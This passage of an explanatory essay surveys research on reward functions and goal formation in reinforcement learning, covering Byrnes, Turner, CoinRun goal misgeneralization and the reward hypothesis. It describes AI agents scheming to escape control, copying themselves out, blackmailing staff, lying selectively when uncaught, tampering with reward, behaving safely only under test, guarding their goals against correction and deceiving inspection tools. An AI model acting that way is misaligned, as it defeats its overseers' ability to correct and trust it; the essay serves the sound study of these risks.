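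Another commenter thought companies might partly solve the problem in the course of building very capable agents. An agent that games its reward will produce research papers that look good but are wrong, or code that passes its tests but doesn't work. Companies would therefore have to learn to specify what they want before they could build very capable agents, and the same methods might also be used to specify good goals.

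Byrnes replied that a company only needs a reward button. For example, the company could tell the agent to make a billion dollars, wait until the money is in the bank and auditors have checked it, and then press the button. He compares this to getting someone addicted to a drug that only you can make. The method works for any task whose results the company can eventually check, for as long as the agent can't seize the button.

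The commenter doubted that an agent able to make a billion dollars would leave the button alone, and thought it would be good news about alignment if it did. Byrnes suggested that the owner could keep the button in an underground bunker, which would delay the disaster but not prevent it. He also thinks the button would fail for AI alignment research, because experts are often convinced by wrong arguments and might press it for a bad idea. The commenter thinks people can check such work much more easily than they can produce it.

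### Lying and getting caught

Byrnes's more general objection covers nearly every reward function in use. He calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Rewards based on wins and losses, profit, exam results or ratings of a language model's writing are all behaviourist.

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* illustrates the problem using two rules, "negative reward for lying" and "negative reward for getting caught lying". These are the same rule when the reward function can only respond to lies that someone or something detects, even though only the second sounds like a bad rule.

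Some invented numbers show how an agent might learn the difference. Suppose that honesty earns 0, that the overseers catch 90% of lies and give each a reward of −1, and that every other lie earns 0.2 because it makes the agent's work look better. The average reward for lying is

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.88

An agent that can't predict which lies will pass will therefore learn to be honest. Over 100 opportunities, an agent that can predict this would earn −88 by always lying, 0 by never lying, and 2 by telling only the ten lies that pass. Training now favours selective lying, although the reward function hasn't changed.

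The agent can gain from lying even if it can't predict perfectly when it will be caught. If it thinks the chance of getting caught is p, a lie earns 0.2 − 1.2p on average, which is positive whenever p is below one in six. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowers the threshold to about 2%. The agent would then lie less often, but it would still gain from any lie it was sure wouldn't be caught.

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that an agent that has learned that breaking rules unnoticed is good would go on to scheme, meaning it would act cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control. It might want to smuggle a copy of itself onto the internet, because this "friend on the outside" could help with almost any goal. The copy could run experiments and hire ghostwriters for an agent that wants to write a great scientific paper, or blackmail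 the laboratory's staff for an agent that wants reward for its own sake.

He grants that this isn't conclusive, since learning algorithms often miss the strategy with the highest reward. He had also been less sure before, writing in the longer *Self-dialogue* earlier in 2025 that he had "long felt confused" about whether such agents would scheme.

Byrnes doubts that the agent would settle on "don't lie" just because it is the simpler rule, since existing agents already learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions increase reward. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent can learn that touching ghosts is bad unless they have turned blue.

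Developers could also set traps, where the agent seems able to misbehave unnoticed but gets caught if it does. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doesn't expect it to change what the agent wants. A prisoner who has tried to escape several times, and suffered each time, will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the front door is open. Likewise, someone who buys a bad scone gets better at recognising bad scones but still likes good ones.

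The prisoner, however, wanted to leave before anyone punished him. A young agent might not yet have any such desire, and early punishment could stop one from forming. Byrnes answers with the example of a child who enjoys climbing trees and then says he wants to go to outer space. Keeping the child out of a rocket is easy, but to stop him from wanting to go, you would have to prevent him from ever enjoying being high up. Similarly, overseers would have to make sure the agent never gained by breaking a rule, even in trivial cases.

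One commenter objected that Byrnes treats the misbehaving AI as perfectly capable and any AI that helps oversee it as flawed. The commenter argued that the overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. The numbers above partly support this, because the agent gains by lying only if it can find lies with a better than five in six chance of passing. In response, Byrnes edited his post to accept that capable AI assistants might keep the agent from drifting very far, but he still claims that the agent would want to escape if it were certain of success.

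The same commenter pointed out that each reward covers only a limited period of the agent's behaviour, so training would encourage seizing power only if doing so increased the reward within that period. Byrnes thinks this is true of current language models but not of an agent that can picture distant consequences and find them good or bad. He gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan.

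### Rewards that depend on thoughts

A reward function can also take the agent's thoughts as an input. For instance, a detector could read the activity of the agent's network and return −1 whenever the agent plans to deceive someone. With a perfect detector, the agent would receive the same penalty for a lie that nobody would otherwise notice as for an obvious one.

Byrnes believes that human social instincts work roughly like this. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button that would get his spouse a bubble tea but make a planet of happy aliens vanish. The aliens are too far away ever to affect us, and nobody would ever find out. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens vanishing is itself unpleasant. An agent with a behaviourist reward would lose nothing by pressing it.

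He thinks that if anyone uses reinforcement learning at all, a safe agent needs rewards of this kind, but that they are not enough. A curiosity reward also depends on the agent's internal state, because it is higher when something surprises the agent, and he thinks this reward makes the problem worse.

A commenter pointed out that an imperfect detector seems to have the same weakness as an imperfect overseer. The agent would learn to avoid the thoughts that the detector recognises and could continue to have the others. Byrnes partly agreed, and elsewhere he warns that training an AI against a tool that reads its thoughts teaches it to hide them. In the lying example, p would become the chance that the detector recognises the plan, and the agent would still gain from plans that the detector misses.

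### Fitting desires too closely or too loosely

Byrnes has struggled to say exactly why the argument against behaviourist rewards should not also apply to a reward that depends on the agent's thoughts. Part of his answer is that such a reward can stop the agent's desires from changing in certain situations.

Byrnes divides what the agent learns into facts and desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches someone a fact without changing what they want, while trying a new hobby and enjoying it gives them a new desire. An agent learns desires by correcting its value function after each reward, which over time brings its desires closer to the reward function. If the reward function has loopholes, so that it also rewards unintended outcomes, the agent will gradually come to want those outcomes. He calls this over-sculpting.

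One remedy is to stop correcting the value function at some point by setting η to 0 in the update rule. The agent would still learn facts and make plans, but its desires would stay as they were. This could work if the agent learned the intended goal before the loopholes, so that programmers could stop in between. Byrnes doubts that it would. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed as soon as they catch it misleading them.

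Programmers could instead choose the desire themselves. In 2023 Byrnes proposed finding the concept of human flourishing inside a trained agent, making it extremely desirable to the agent, and preventing any other desire from becoming as strong. He has since grown more pessimistic about this because of a problem he calls under-sculpting. A concept such as flourishing is a loose bundle of associations, which shift as the agent learns. Suppose the agent has to decide whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith would be helping them. Some associations of "helping" fit this case and others don't, and new technology would produce far stranger cases. A person would think it over and consult their feelings, but the agent would have only the concept as it stood when the programmers fixed it.

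An agent may also keep its own desires from changing. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become someone who wants cigarettes. A capable agent could similarly avoid experiences that would change its goals, or edit its own code to preserve them. Which goals it preserved would then depend on what it happened to learn first, and perhaps on the random numbers used to initialize its network. This would make its goals harder to predict than those of an over-sculpted agent, where we can at least look at the reward function and ask what would score highly.

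Byrnes describes the choice as "pick your poison." One commenter objected that the two terms make a middle ground sound safe, when an agent can have both problems at once. Another proposed treating the reward function as a starting point and raising the AI like a child, by talking to it and teaching it before it becomes too powerful. Byrnes agrees that the training environment matters, but thinks no environment can make up for a bad enough reward function. An agent that keeps learning will also end up in the real world, where its programmers no longer control what it experiences.

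### The reward function he hopes to find

Byrnes still thinks a good reward function probably exists, and his job is to look for one. His main evidence is that some very capable and ambitious people are also kind. He doesn't consider this conclusive, because becoming kind might require growing up in a human body, among other people and at human speed, which would be impractical for a machine.

The reward function Byrnes has in mind would not have to list everything that people value. People aren't born with views on slavery or the rights of computer programs, but reach them by reasoning from a much smaller set of feelings, such as compassion and the wish to be well thought of. Byrnes argues that if this process can lead people to good views, it could do the same for a machine with similar drives and reasoning ability. Programmers might even adjust the strength of each drive, for example by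 making the machine less interested in status. The code could be fairly short, but it would be quite different from a reward for profit or exam results.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses three ways this could go wrong. The machine might care about the wrong group of beings. Honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between people and a superintelligence. And desires about future outcomes might eventually crowd out the desire to act honestly and helpfully.

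A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* doubts that anything so specific is needed. The commenter argues that our ancestors did better if they seemed to be good allies, and that this selection produced people who mostly are good allies, because pretending is hard and others see through it. Similar selection should work on AI, in the commenter's view, especially since developers can observe everything it does.

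Byrnes doesn't think pretending is hard for an agent that feels nothing about it. People, for example, switch easily between talking about a television character and talking about the actor. He also points out that evolution selected the human reward function itself over many generations, whereas AI programmers write a reward function and then select only the behaviour that scores well on it.

A commenter on *Reward Function Design* suggests that programmers could imitate evolution by searching over reward functions in simulation. Byrnes replies that this would help only if the set they searched contained some good reward functions, an objection he also makes to Silver and Sutton's adjustable weights. A reward function that worked in simulation might also fail outside it, for example by producing an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but not for people.

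A different proposal in the same thread would make the agent cautious instead of kind. The agent would value wealth w according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. However rich the agent becomes, u never exceeds 1. Suppose it could try to seize control of everything, with probability p of success and nothing if it fails. It would prefer a guaranteed payment of w whenever 1 − e^(−αw) is greater than p. With α at 1 per dollar and a 90% chance of success, $2.31 would be enough to buy its cooperation.

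This rule is simple, and the designer doesn't need to know what the agent would spend the money on. But it works only if the agent believes that people will pay, and that it would lose the payment if it tried to take over and failed. The agent must also actually have this attitude to risk. If training instead produced an agent that acts cautiously only while its overseers are watching, the formula would not describe what it wants.

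## The case that reward trains an agent without fixing its goal

Silver, Sutton and Byrnes disagree about what a powerful agent would want, but all three look for the answer in its reward function. Alex Turner made the same assumption during his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, but later decided it was wrong. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and so gradually shapes how the agent thinks. The agent may develop goals during training, but it need not want reward or the outcomes that the reward function scores highest.

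### What one reward changes

Turner's argument covers policy-gradient methods, a family of model-free algorithms that adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, follows this rule:

θ ← θ + ηG ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ is the adjustable numbers in the agent's network, π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, G is the return that followed the action, and η is the step size. The last term, ∇log π(a|s), is the change to θ that most quickly makes the action more likely. The return sets the size and sign of the step.

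Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, and one adjustable score for each, θ_A and θ_B, both starting at 0. The probability of A is

π(A) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B) = 50%

The agent happens to choose A and gets a reward of 1. For this kind of policy, the rule raises the chosen action's score by η(1 − π(A)) and lowers the other score by the same amount. With η at 1, θ_A becomes 0.5, θ_B becomes −0.5, and the probability of A rises to about 73%. A second reward of 1 for choosing A would raise it to about 82%. If the first reward had been 0, the probability of A would have stayed at 50%, and a reward of −1 would have cut it to 27%.

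The reward appears in this rule only as a multiplier. Unless the designer adds it to the agent's observations, the policy never receives it as input, and the agent can run without the reward function after training.

The rule also can't reinforce an action that the agent never takes. Suppose there is a third action, pressing a button that gives a reward of 1,000, and the agent takes it on average once in a million steps. In 10,000 steps, the agent has about a 1% chance of pressing the button, and until it does, the 1,000 has no effect on the policy. Meanwhile, every rewarded choice of A makes the agent slightly less likely to press the button.

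Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms always reach the policy with the highest return. Turner argues that real agents don't meet the conditions of these proofs, since an agent that tried every action even once would quickly kill itself. An agent can therefore miss a huge reward, much as people who avoid an addictive drug never come to crave it.

### Why an agent might leave its reward button alone

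Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was using to recognise trash and move its arm. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because it is much less obvious why a robot would want someone to update its cognition.

However, the robot might think "putting trash away leads to reward" from the beginning, and training would then strengthen that thought. Turner answers that if the room had blue walls, nobody would worry about the robot thinking "putting trash away leads to blue walls". This comparison is weak, because the reward depends on what the robot does with the trash and the color of the walls doesn't. More convincingly, he suggests that an agent will usually learn to care about things like trash before it starts to reason about reward.

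Once the robot understands the button, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to do so more often, and that it would then leave trash on the floor. A robot that cares about trash would therefore not press the button. The same reasoning works for most other goals. A less sophisticated robot might press the button by accident and be trained to keep pressing it, so Turner would keep the button out of its reach until it can foresee the consequences.

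He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or do the task, but not both. He expects reward to be a secondary motive for some agents, but he doesn't expect it to be their main one.

In Byrnes's picture, repeated corrections pull an agent's desires towards its reward function, including its loopholes, unless something stops the process. But Turner thinks a capable agent would foresee some of those corrections and avoid them. If so, early training matters a great deal, because it gives the agent the desires it later protects.

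### Planning, memory and selection

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training. Many impressive systems fall outside that limit, including some that search for high predicted reward every time they act. AlphaZero searches for the move with the best predicted result, and some language-model systems generate many answers and return the one that a reward model scores highest. Turner also accepts that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that explicitly maximises reward, would kill its makers and then reward itself forever, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like it.

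If the most capable agents are planners, as Byrnes expects, the exception may cover the cases that matter most. But most planners judge their plans by a learned value function, so they pursue their own estimate of reward. The quality of that estimate still depends on training.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, objected that even model-free training can produce an agent that pursues reward. A simple network without memory, trained on a machine with two levers where only the left one gives a reward, learns to pull left. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training gradually changes its behavior. A network that remembers its recent rewards can instead be trained on machines where the rewarded lever sometimes switches. After a switch, it might pull the wrong lever five times, get nothing, and change to the other one, without any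 update to its weights. Both networks are trained with the same kind of update rule, but the second learns a policy that tracks reward.

The agent that followed a misleading bot between coloured spheres could also observe its rewards, but it ignored them. The bot had always been right during training, so the agent had gained little by checking its rewards. The lever-puller's training included switches, so checking helped. Whether policy-gradient training produces an agent that tracks reward therefore depends partly on the environment. Gwern's example doesn't quite produce a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling levers involves no separate task that the agent could sacrifice for reward.

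Other critics argue that developers tune their algorithms and discard agents that score badly, so the remaining agents should be good at getting reward. Turner agrees that training selects for high reward but says that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that seek reward, the goal or red things all do equally well. This reply works only while reward, the goal and red objects always occur together. A designer can eliminate the agents that seek red things by adding other red objects.

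### Cheating without wanting reward

By 2025, language models often cheated in training and in use, for instance by writing code that returned the expected test results without solving the problem. Many people took this as evidence against Turner's argument, and he responded in a later essay.

Turner points out that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. A model that writes the expected answers into its code is gaming the specification, whereas a reward optimizer would target the reward signal itself, for instance by overwriting the code that computes it. Only the second behaviour would contradict the 2022 essay, and Turner says researchers have seen very little of it. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

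A model's own reasoning isn't conclusive evidence that reward is its final goal. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it might be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI. It might also want reward as a means to something else.

Turner proposes a stricter test, under which he would count himself wrong if ordinary training produced a system that tried to influence the reward signal and, across varied tasks, chose to get reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time. He has also become less confident. In 2022 he assumed that an agent learns about reward late, after it has acquired other goals. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about pursuing reward from the first step.

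The distinction defends Turner's claim about motives, but the agent can still harm its user. The fitness agent that locks its user in a gym by day and sedates them at night produces real steps and real sleep, without tampering with its reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay about when reward-seeking emerges, used a similar example to separate whether an agent seeks reward from whether it behaves well.

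### The coin experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, first showed an agent running past the coin it had been rewarded for reaching. The agent played a video game called CoinRun, with only the pixels on the screen as input. It got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied enough that the agent couldn't memorise a route, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

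A success rate alone could hide this failure, since the coin often lies on the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference might only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

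Langosco and colleagues kept the reward function the same but placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. This made the agent much better at going for the coin in new levels, and more random placement helped further.

They also studied the agent's policy and its critic, the learned value function, separately. The critic gave high values to images from the end of a level, whether or not they contained a coin. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest value to the place just before the wall, so a policy that maximized the critic's value would have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right. Training with one reward function had produced a critic that valued the wall and a policy that moved right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

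In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is hard to call an error, because nothing in training determined whether colour or shape mattered. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

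To check that such behaviour is goal-directed, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path through a simple grid, one in which the agent was heading for some square and one in which it was following a fixed habit with no goal. When they moved the goal and the agent went to the old location, their method gave the goal explanation a probability of 99.99%. It gave that explanation a probability of about 7% when they moved the starting point and an agent that had memorised its route got stuck.

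### Mistakes that the agent's own skill creates

Designers can place coins randomly if they know that location might mislead the agent. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, the unfamiliar situation arose because the agent had become more competent. The agent got reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them remained. It kept learning throughout, and nobody reset the world. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement was good, so the goals "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" would have produced the same progress. Once skilled, it destroyed all the trees in most copies of the world. It then spent a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing.

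Silver and Sutton hope that continual learning will correct mistakes like this one, and here it did. But in a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent also drove them extinct, so later correction couldn't help.

Another example involved no reward. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example conversations in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked, "What's 6?" Learning from any limited set of examples can leave a goal undetermined in this way.

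Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to go wrong. The examples show that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal, but they don't show how often this happens.

### What an agent's training history leaves behind

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether one could predict an agent's goals in new situations from its training. Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of +1, and every other step gave −0.1. The researchers trained twelve agents to seek one object each, then retrained copies on a second object, making 108 agents in total.

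They tested each agent in mazes that contained two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that it had never encountered. Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose between two objects. The researchers therefore checked whether the choices made sense together, by giving each object a score and predicting

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

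With this formula, an object that scores 1 point more than another wins about 73% of the time. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations their reward had never covered.

These preferences reflected the agents' whole history. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object didn't have. When both objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the agents learned less about new features. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the agents' final preferences considerably.

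The policy-gradient rule may partly explain this. In the two-action example, the first success raised A's score by 0.5, but once the agent chooses A 99% of the time, each success adds only 0.01. An agent that already succeeds at its second task because of an old preference has little left to learn. Brown and Young's simple simulation of how a handful of preferences change during training predicted the agents' choices well. An agent's goals may therefore be quite predictable, but only to someone who knows its whole training history, including the order of the stages. These agents were small networks in mazes, and a language model has a far longer training history.

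### When reward-seeking should win

*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when training should favour agents that think about reward. The essay divides an AI's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about how it will be graded and those where it just does the task. Let p be the proportion of attempts with reward-seeking reasoning, and let s_R and s_L be the average rewards with and without it. With a policy-gradient method, the average push on the log-odds of p is proportional to

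p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L)

Reward-seeking spreads only while it earns more reward than doing the task directly, and it spreads slowly while it is rare. If it earns 0.2 more, the push toward it is 0.05 when its frequency, p, is 50%, but only about 0.002 when p is 1%. Meanwhile, the AI is getting better at doing the task directly. If this closes the gap in reward before p has grown much, the push disappears and reward-seeking stays rare.

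Training on many tasks can change the outcome. Suppose that when an AI learns to think about the grader in one environment, a tenth of the effect carries over to every other environment, while task-specific skills don't carry over at all. Training in 100 environments then reinforces reward-seeking 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as much as training in one, but task-specific skills improve no faster. In the essay's simulations, sufficiently varied training made reward-seeking dominate even when the AI started with only a slight tendency towards it.

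The model is crude because it treats every attempt as purely one kind or the other and assumes that practice at the task itself doesn't help the reward-seeker. The simulations also assume that reward-seeking earns more reward on average than direct skills and carries over between tasks at least as well. One commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over between many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should favour general skills of all kinds, so reward-seeking has to compete with the others.

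Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more formal account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, trait selection decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and they tested it on several models and training methods. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for reward-seeking directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They taught a model what its grader and another authority each prefer, then tracked whose preferences it followed during reinforcement learning. vigji repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) and found that reinforcement learning had not made it a reward-seeker.

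If varied training does favour reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* suggests, that complicates its use as the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization. Randomizing the coin's position teaches an agent that reaching the right-hand end of a level isn't what matters. But no arrangement of coins can favour "get the coin" over "get whatever earns reward", because the second goal earns at least as much reward in every episode, and more when the designer rewards something other than getting the coin. Variety removes narrow proxies such as location but leaves both the intended goal and reward-seeking as possibilities.

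General motives other than reward could also survive training. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an AI might instead want strong reinforcement for each action, or want its developers to deploy it, regardless of the reward it gets. These motives could all lead to the same behaviour during training.

### Whether a reward can fix a stable goal by itself

Turner advises designers to stop looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise and to work out what kind of thinking each reward will produce in the agent. A stronger claim is that no reward expressed as a single number can give an agent a stable goal, however well the designer chooses it. If so, designers must also rely on pretraining, the environment, constraints on the agent and inspection of its network.

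Experiments with further training give this claim some support. Brown and Young's agents kept old preferences after their reward changed, which is desirable only if those preferences were right. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests. Some of these shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. In some cases the models' ordinary performance scores stayed the same or rose, so a designer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the problem.

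The argument from new situations is stronger. Suppose one designer rewards an agent for reaching a coin and another rewards it for reaching the end wall, and both use levels where the coin lies against the wall. If they start with the same network and the same random numbers, every reward and every update will be identical, so they will end up with the same agent. The parts of a reward function that never come up in training therefore have no effect on a model-free agent.

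A more capable agent will face many such situations, because some features of the world don't vary during training. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an AI learns to arrange a woman's social life at a time when she likes meeting friends in restaurants. When a pandemic begins, she asks for a video call, but the AI tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant and lies about the risk. It understands what she wants, but its goal is still to schedule meetings in restaurants.

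If an agent can change itself, its acquired goal matters even more. The trash robot protects its goal by leaving the button alone. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, adds that such an AI would probably still want to control the button, so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. If training had produced a reward optimizer instead, it would want the button for its own sake. We can't tell from the reward function alone which of these agents training will produce.

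These arguments establish that reward leaves the goal underdetermined, but not that a simple reward can't lead to the right one. CoinRun's one-line reward worked much better once 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins. *CoinRun* also describes a different algorithm, ACE, which first learned from levels where the coin was always on the right. It then kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward information, and it goes back for coins where the standard agent gets stuck. The reward in the original levels had left both goals open, and a different way of learning was enough to reach the intended one.

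A designer could also build the reward function into the agent's planner, as LeCun proposes with his hard-wired costs. The coin reward and the wall reward would then produce different agents even after identical training, because each agent's planner would apply its own reward to imagined situations. This avoids one source of underdetermination, though the designer would still have to get the function right.

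### Sharing the work

What an agent learns always depends on its starting network, learning algorithm and environment as well as its reward. The practical question is how much a designer can control what it learns through the other three.

Pretraining matters most where the reward doesn't distinguish between behaviours. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers an AI that can complete a coding task while happy or while distressed, and gets the same reward either way. Suppose that at first it succeeds happily 20% of the time, succeeds in distress 10% of the time and fails 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for success and an average reward of 0.3, the average update raises an action's score by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for happy success and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for distressed success. Happy success gains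 more because it was more common to begin with. If we keep applying the average update in small steps until the AI fails only 1% of the time, the ratio of happy to distressed success grows from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1.

So reinforcement learning could strengthen a good or bad character from pretraining even if the reward ignores it. But the starting point doesn't fully determine the result. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model 60 times with rewards that the model gave itself. The runs used the same prompts in the same order, yet the resulting models ranged from one that professed love for the universe to one that praised its own answers as perfect. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it is an extreme case because the reward could change along with the model.

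Constraints can make up for some of what the designer doesn't know. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several networks that all did well in training and asking a person to decide whenever they disagree. If one network has learned to go to the coin and another to the end wall, they will disagree as soon as the coin moves. But an agent that may act only when all the networks agree may ask for help too often to be useful. And if all the networks have learned to run to the wall, they won't disagree when the coin moves, so the person won't be asked.

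The hardest case is an agent that hides its goal. Shah and colleagues compare two highly capable models. The first does its task as its designers intended. The second has a different goal, knows that people would shut it down if they found out, and behaves exactly like the first throughout training. A reward that depends only on behaviour gives both models the same score, so the designers would have to look at the computation inside the network to tell them apart. Shah and colleagues think this could work, because the second model must in some sense know that its designers would object, and a tool might detect that knowledge. Like Byrnes, they warn that the approach could also produce a model that deceives the tool.

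## Whether a single number can express every goal

Before asking whether an agent will adopt a goal, a designer has to find a reward function that expresses it, and such a function may not exist. In his 2004 reward hypothesis, Sutton proposed that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives, which would mean that such a function always exists. Researchers call a single number a scalar and a list of numbers a vector.

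Whether a reward function can express every goal is a separate question from the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is about whether maximising reward can produce intelligence. Maximising a reward for collecting pebbles could make an agent highly intelligent even if some other goals had no reward function. Every goal could also have a reward function even if maximising one never made an agent intelligent.

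Murphy notes that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what we mean by "goals and purposes". Two groups of researchers have defined this phrase precisely, one starting from preferences about what happens and the other from lists of acceptable behaviour.

### Five conditions on a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does, in order. The preferences can belong to the agent or to its designer, who may observe things the agent doesn't. They also cover gambles, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another.

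A Markov reward function depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a function can express a goal if and only if the preferences that define the goal meet five conditions, four of which come from the economic theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They let the discount factor vary from step to step. They have also published a version of the proof that a computer can check.

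Completeness means that, for any two histories, the designer either prefers one or considers them equally good. A judge who values both justice and mercy, and thinks neither can be measured against the other, has no such ranking when the two conflict.

Transitivity rules out preferences that go in circles. Suppose a taxi company prefers whichever route is better on at least two of three measures: safety, speed and energy use. Route A ranks first for safety, second for speed and third for energy use. On the same measures, route B ranks second, third and first, and route C ranks third, first and second. The company then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so giving each route a single number can't reproduce its preferences.

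Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This fails for a designer who thinks killing a pedestrian is infinitely worse than delivering a parcel late. A gamble between an on-time delivery and a death is worse than a late delivery if there is any chance of the death, and better if there is none, so there is no break-even point. With an ordinary reward, there is always a break-even point. For example, with a penalty of 1,000,000 for a death and a reward of 1 for each minute saved, an agent would accept a risk of just under one in 100,000 to save ten minutes.

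Independence means that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. People often violate this. Many prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The only difference is that the first choice adds an 89% chance of $1 million to both options. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a goal from what people do in pursuit of it.

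They added the fifth condition, which concerns time. Under it, adding the same step to the beginning of two histories may weaken our preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step, but can't reverse it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives an example that violates this condition, in which a robot should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't yet been served. Waiting is better than bringing coffee unless the previous step was a request, so adding a request to the beginning reverses the preference.

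A goal that fails only this last condition still has a reward function, but one that needs to know the past. Let u(h) be the score that the designer's preferences give to history h. The reward for a new step t is then the amount by which it changes the score:

r = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

In the worst case, computing this requires remembering everything that has happened. The coffee robot only needs to remember whether a request is outstanding.

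### Same lever, both rooms

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers three ways a designer might define a task by the behaviour they want. The designer might specify a set of acceptable policies, all of which must earn more reward than any policy outside the set. They might instead rank policies, perhaps as great, good and dangerous. They might also rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, for example by asking the agent to reach a goal safely within 30 steps or else a nearer point within 20. For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues prove that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

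One goal that a Markov reward can't express is for a robot to go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and the reward can't take that into account.

We can derive the result in a smaller case. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, X and Y, and in each room pulls a lever left or right. The designer will accept left in both rooms or right in both, but not a mixture. A Markov reward function consists of four numbers here: x_L and x_R for the two pulls in room X, and y_L and y_R for those in room Y. If the agent starts in X, let a = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … be the total discounted weight of its steps in X, and b = γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … the weight of its steps in Y. The four policies have these returns:

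- left-left: a·x_L + b·y_L
- right-right: a·x_R + b·y_R
- left-right: a·x_L + b·y_R
- right-left: a·x_R + b·y_L

The returns of the two good policies add up to a(x_L + x_R) + b(y_L + y_R), and so do the returns of the two bad ones. If each good policy had a higher return than each bad one, the good pair would have the larger sum. So no choice of the four numbers works, whatever the discount factor.

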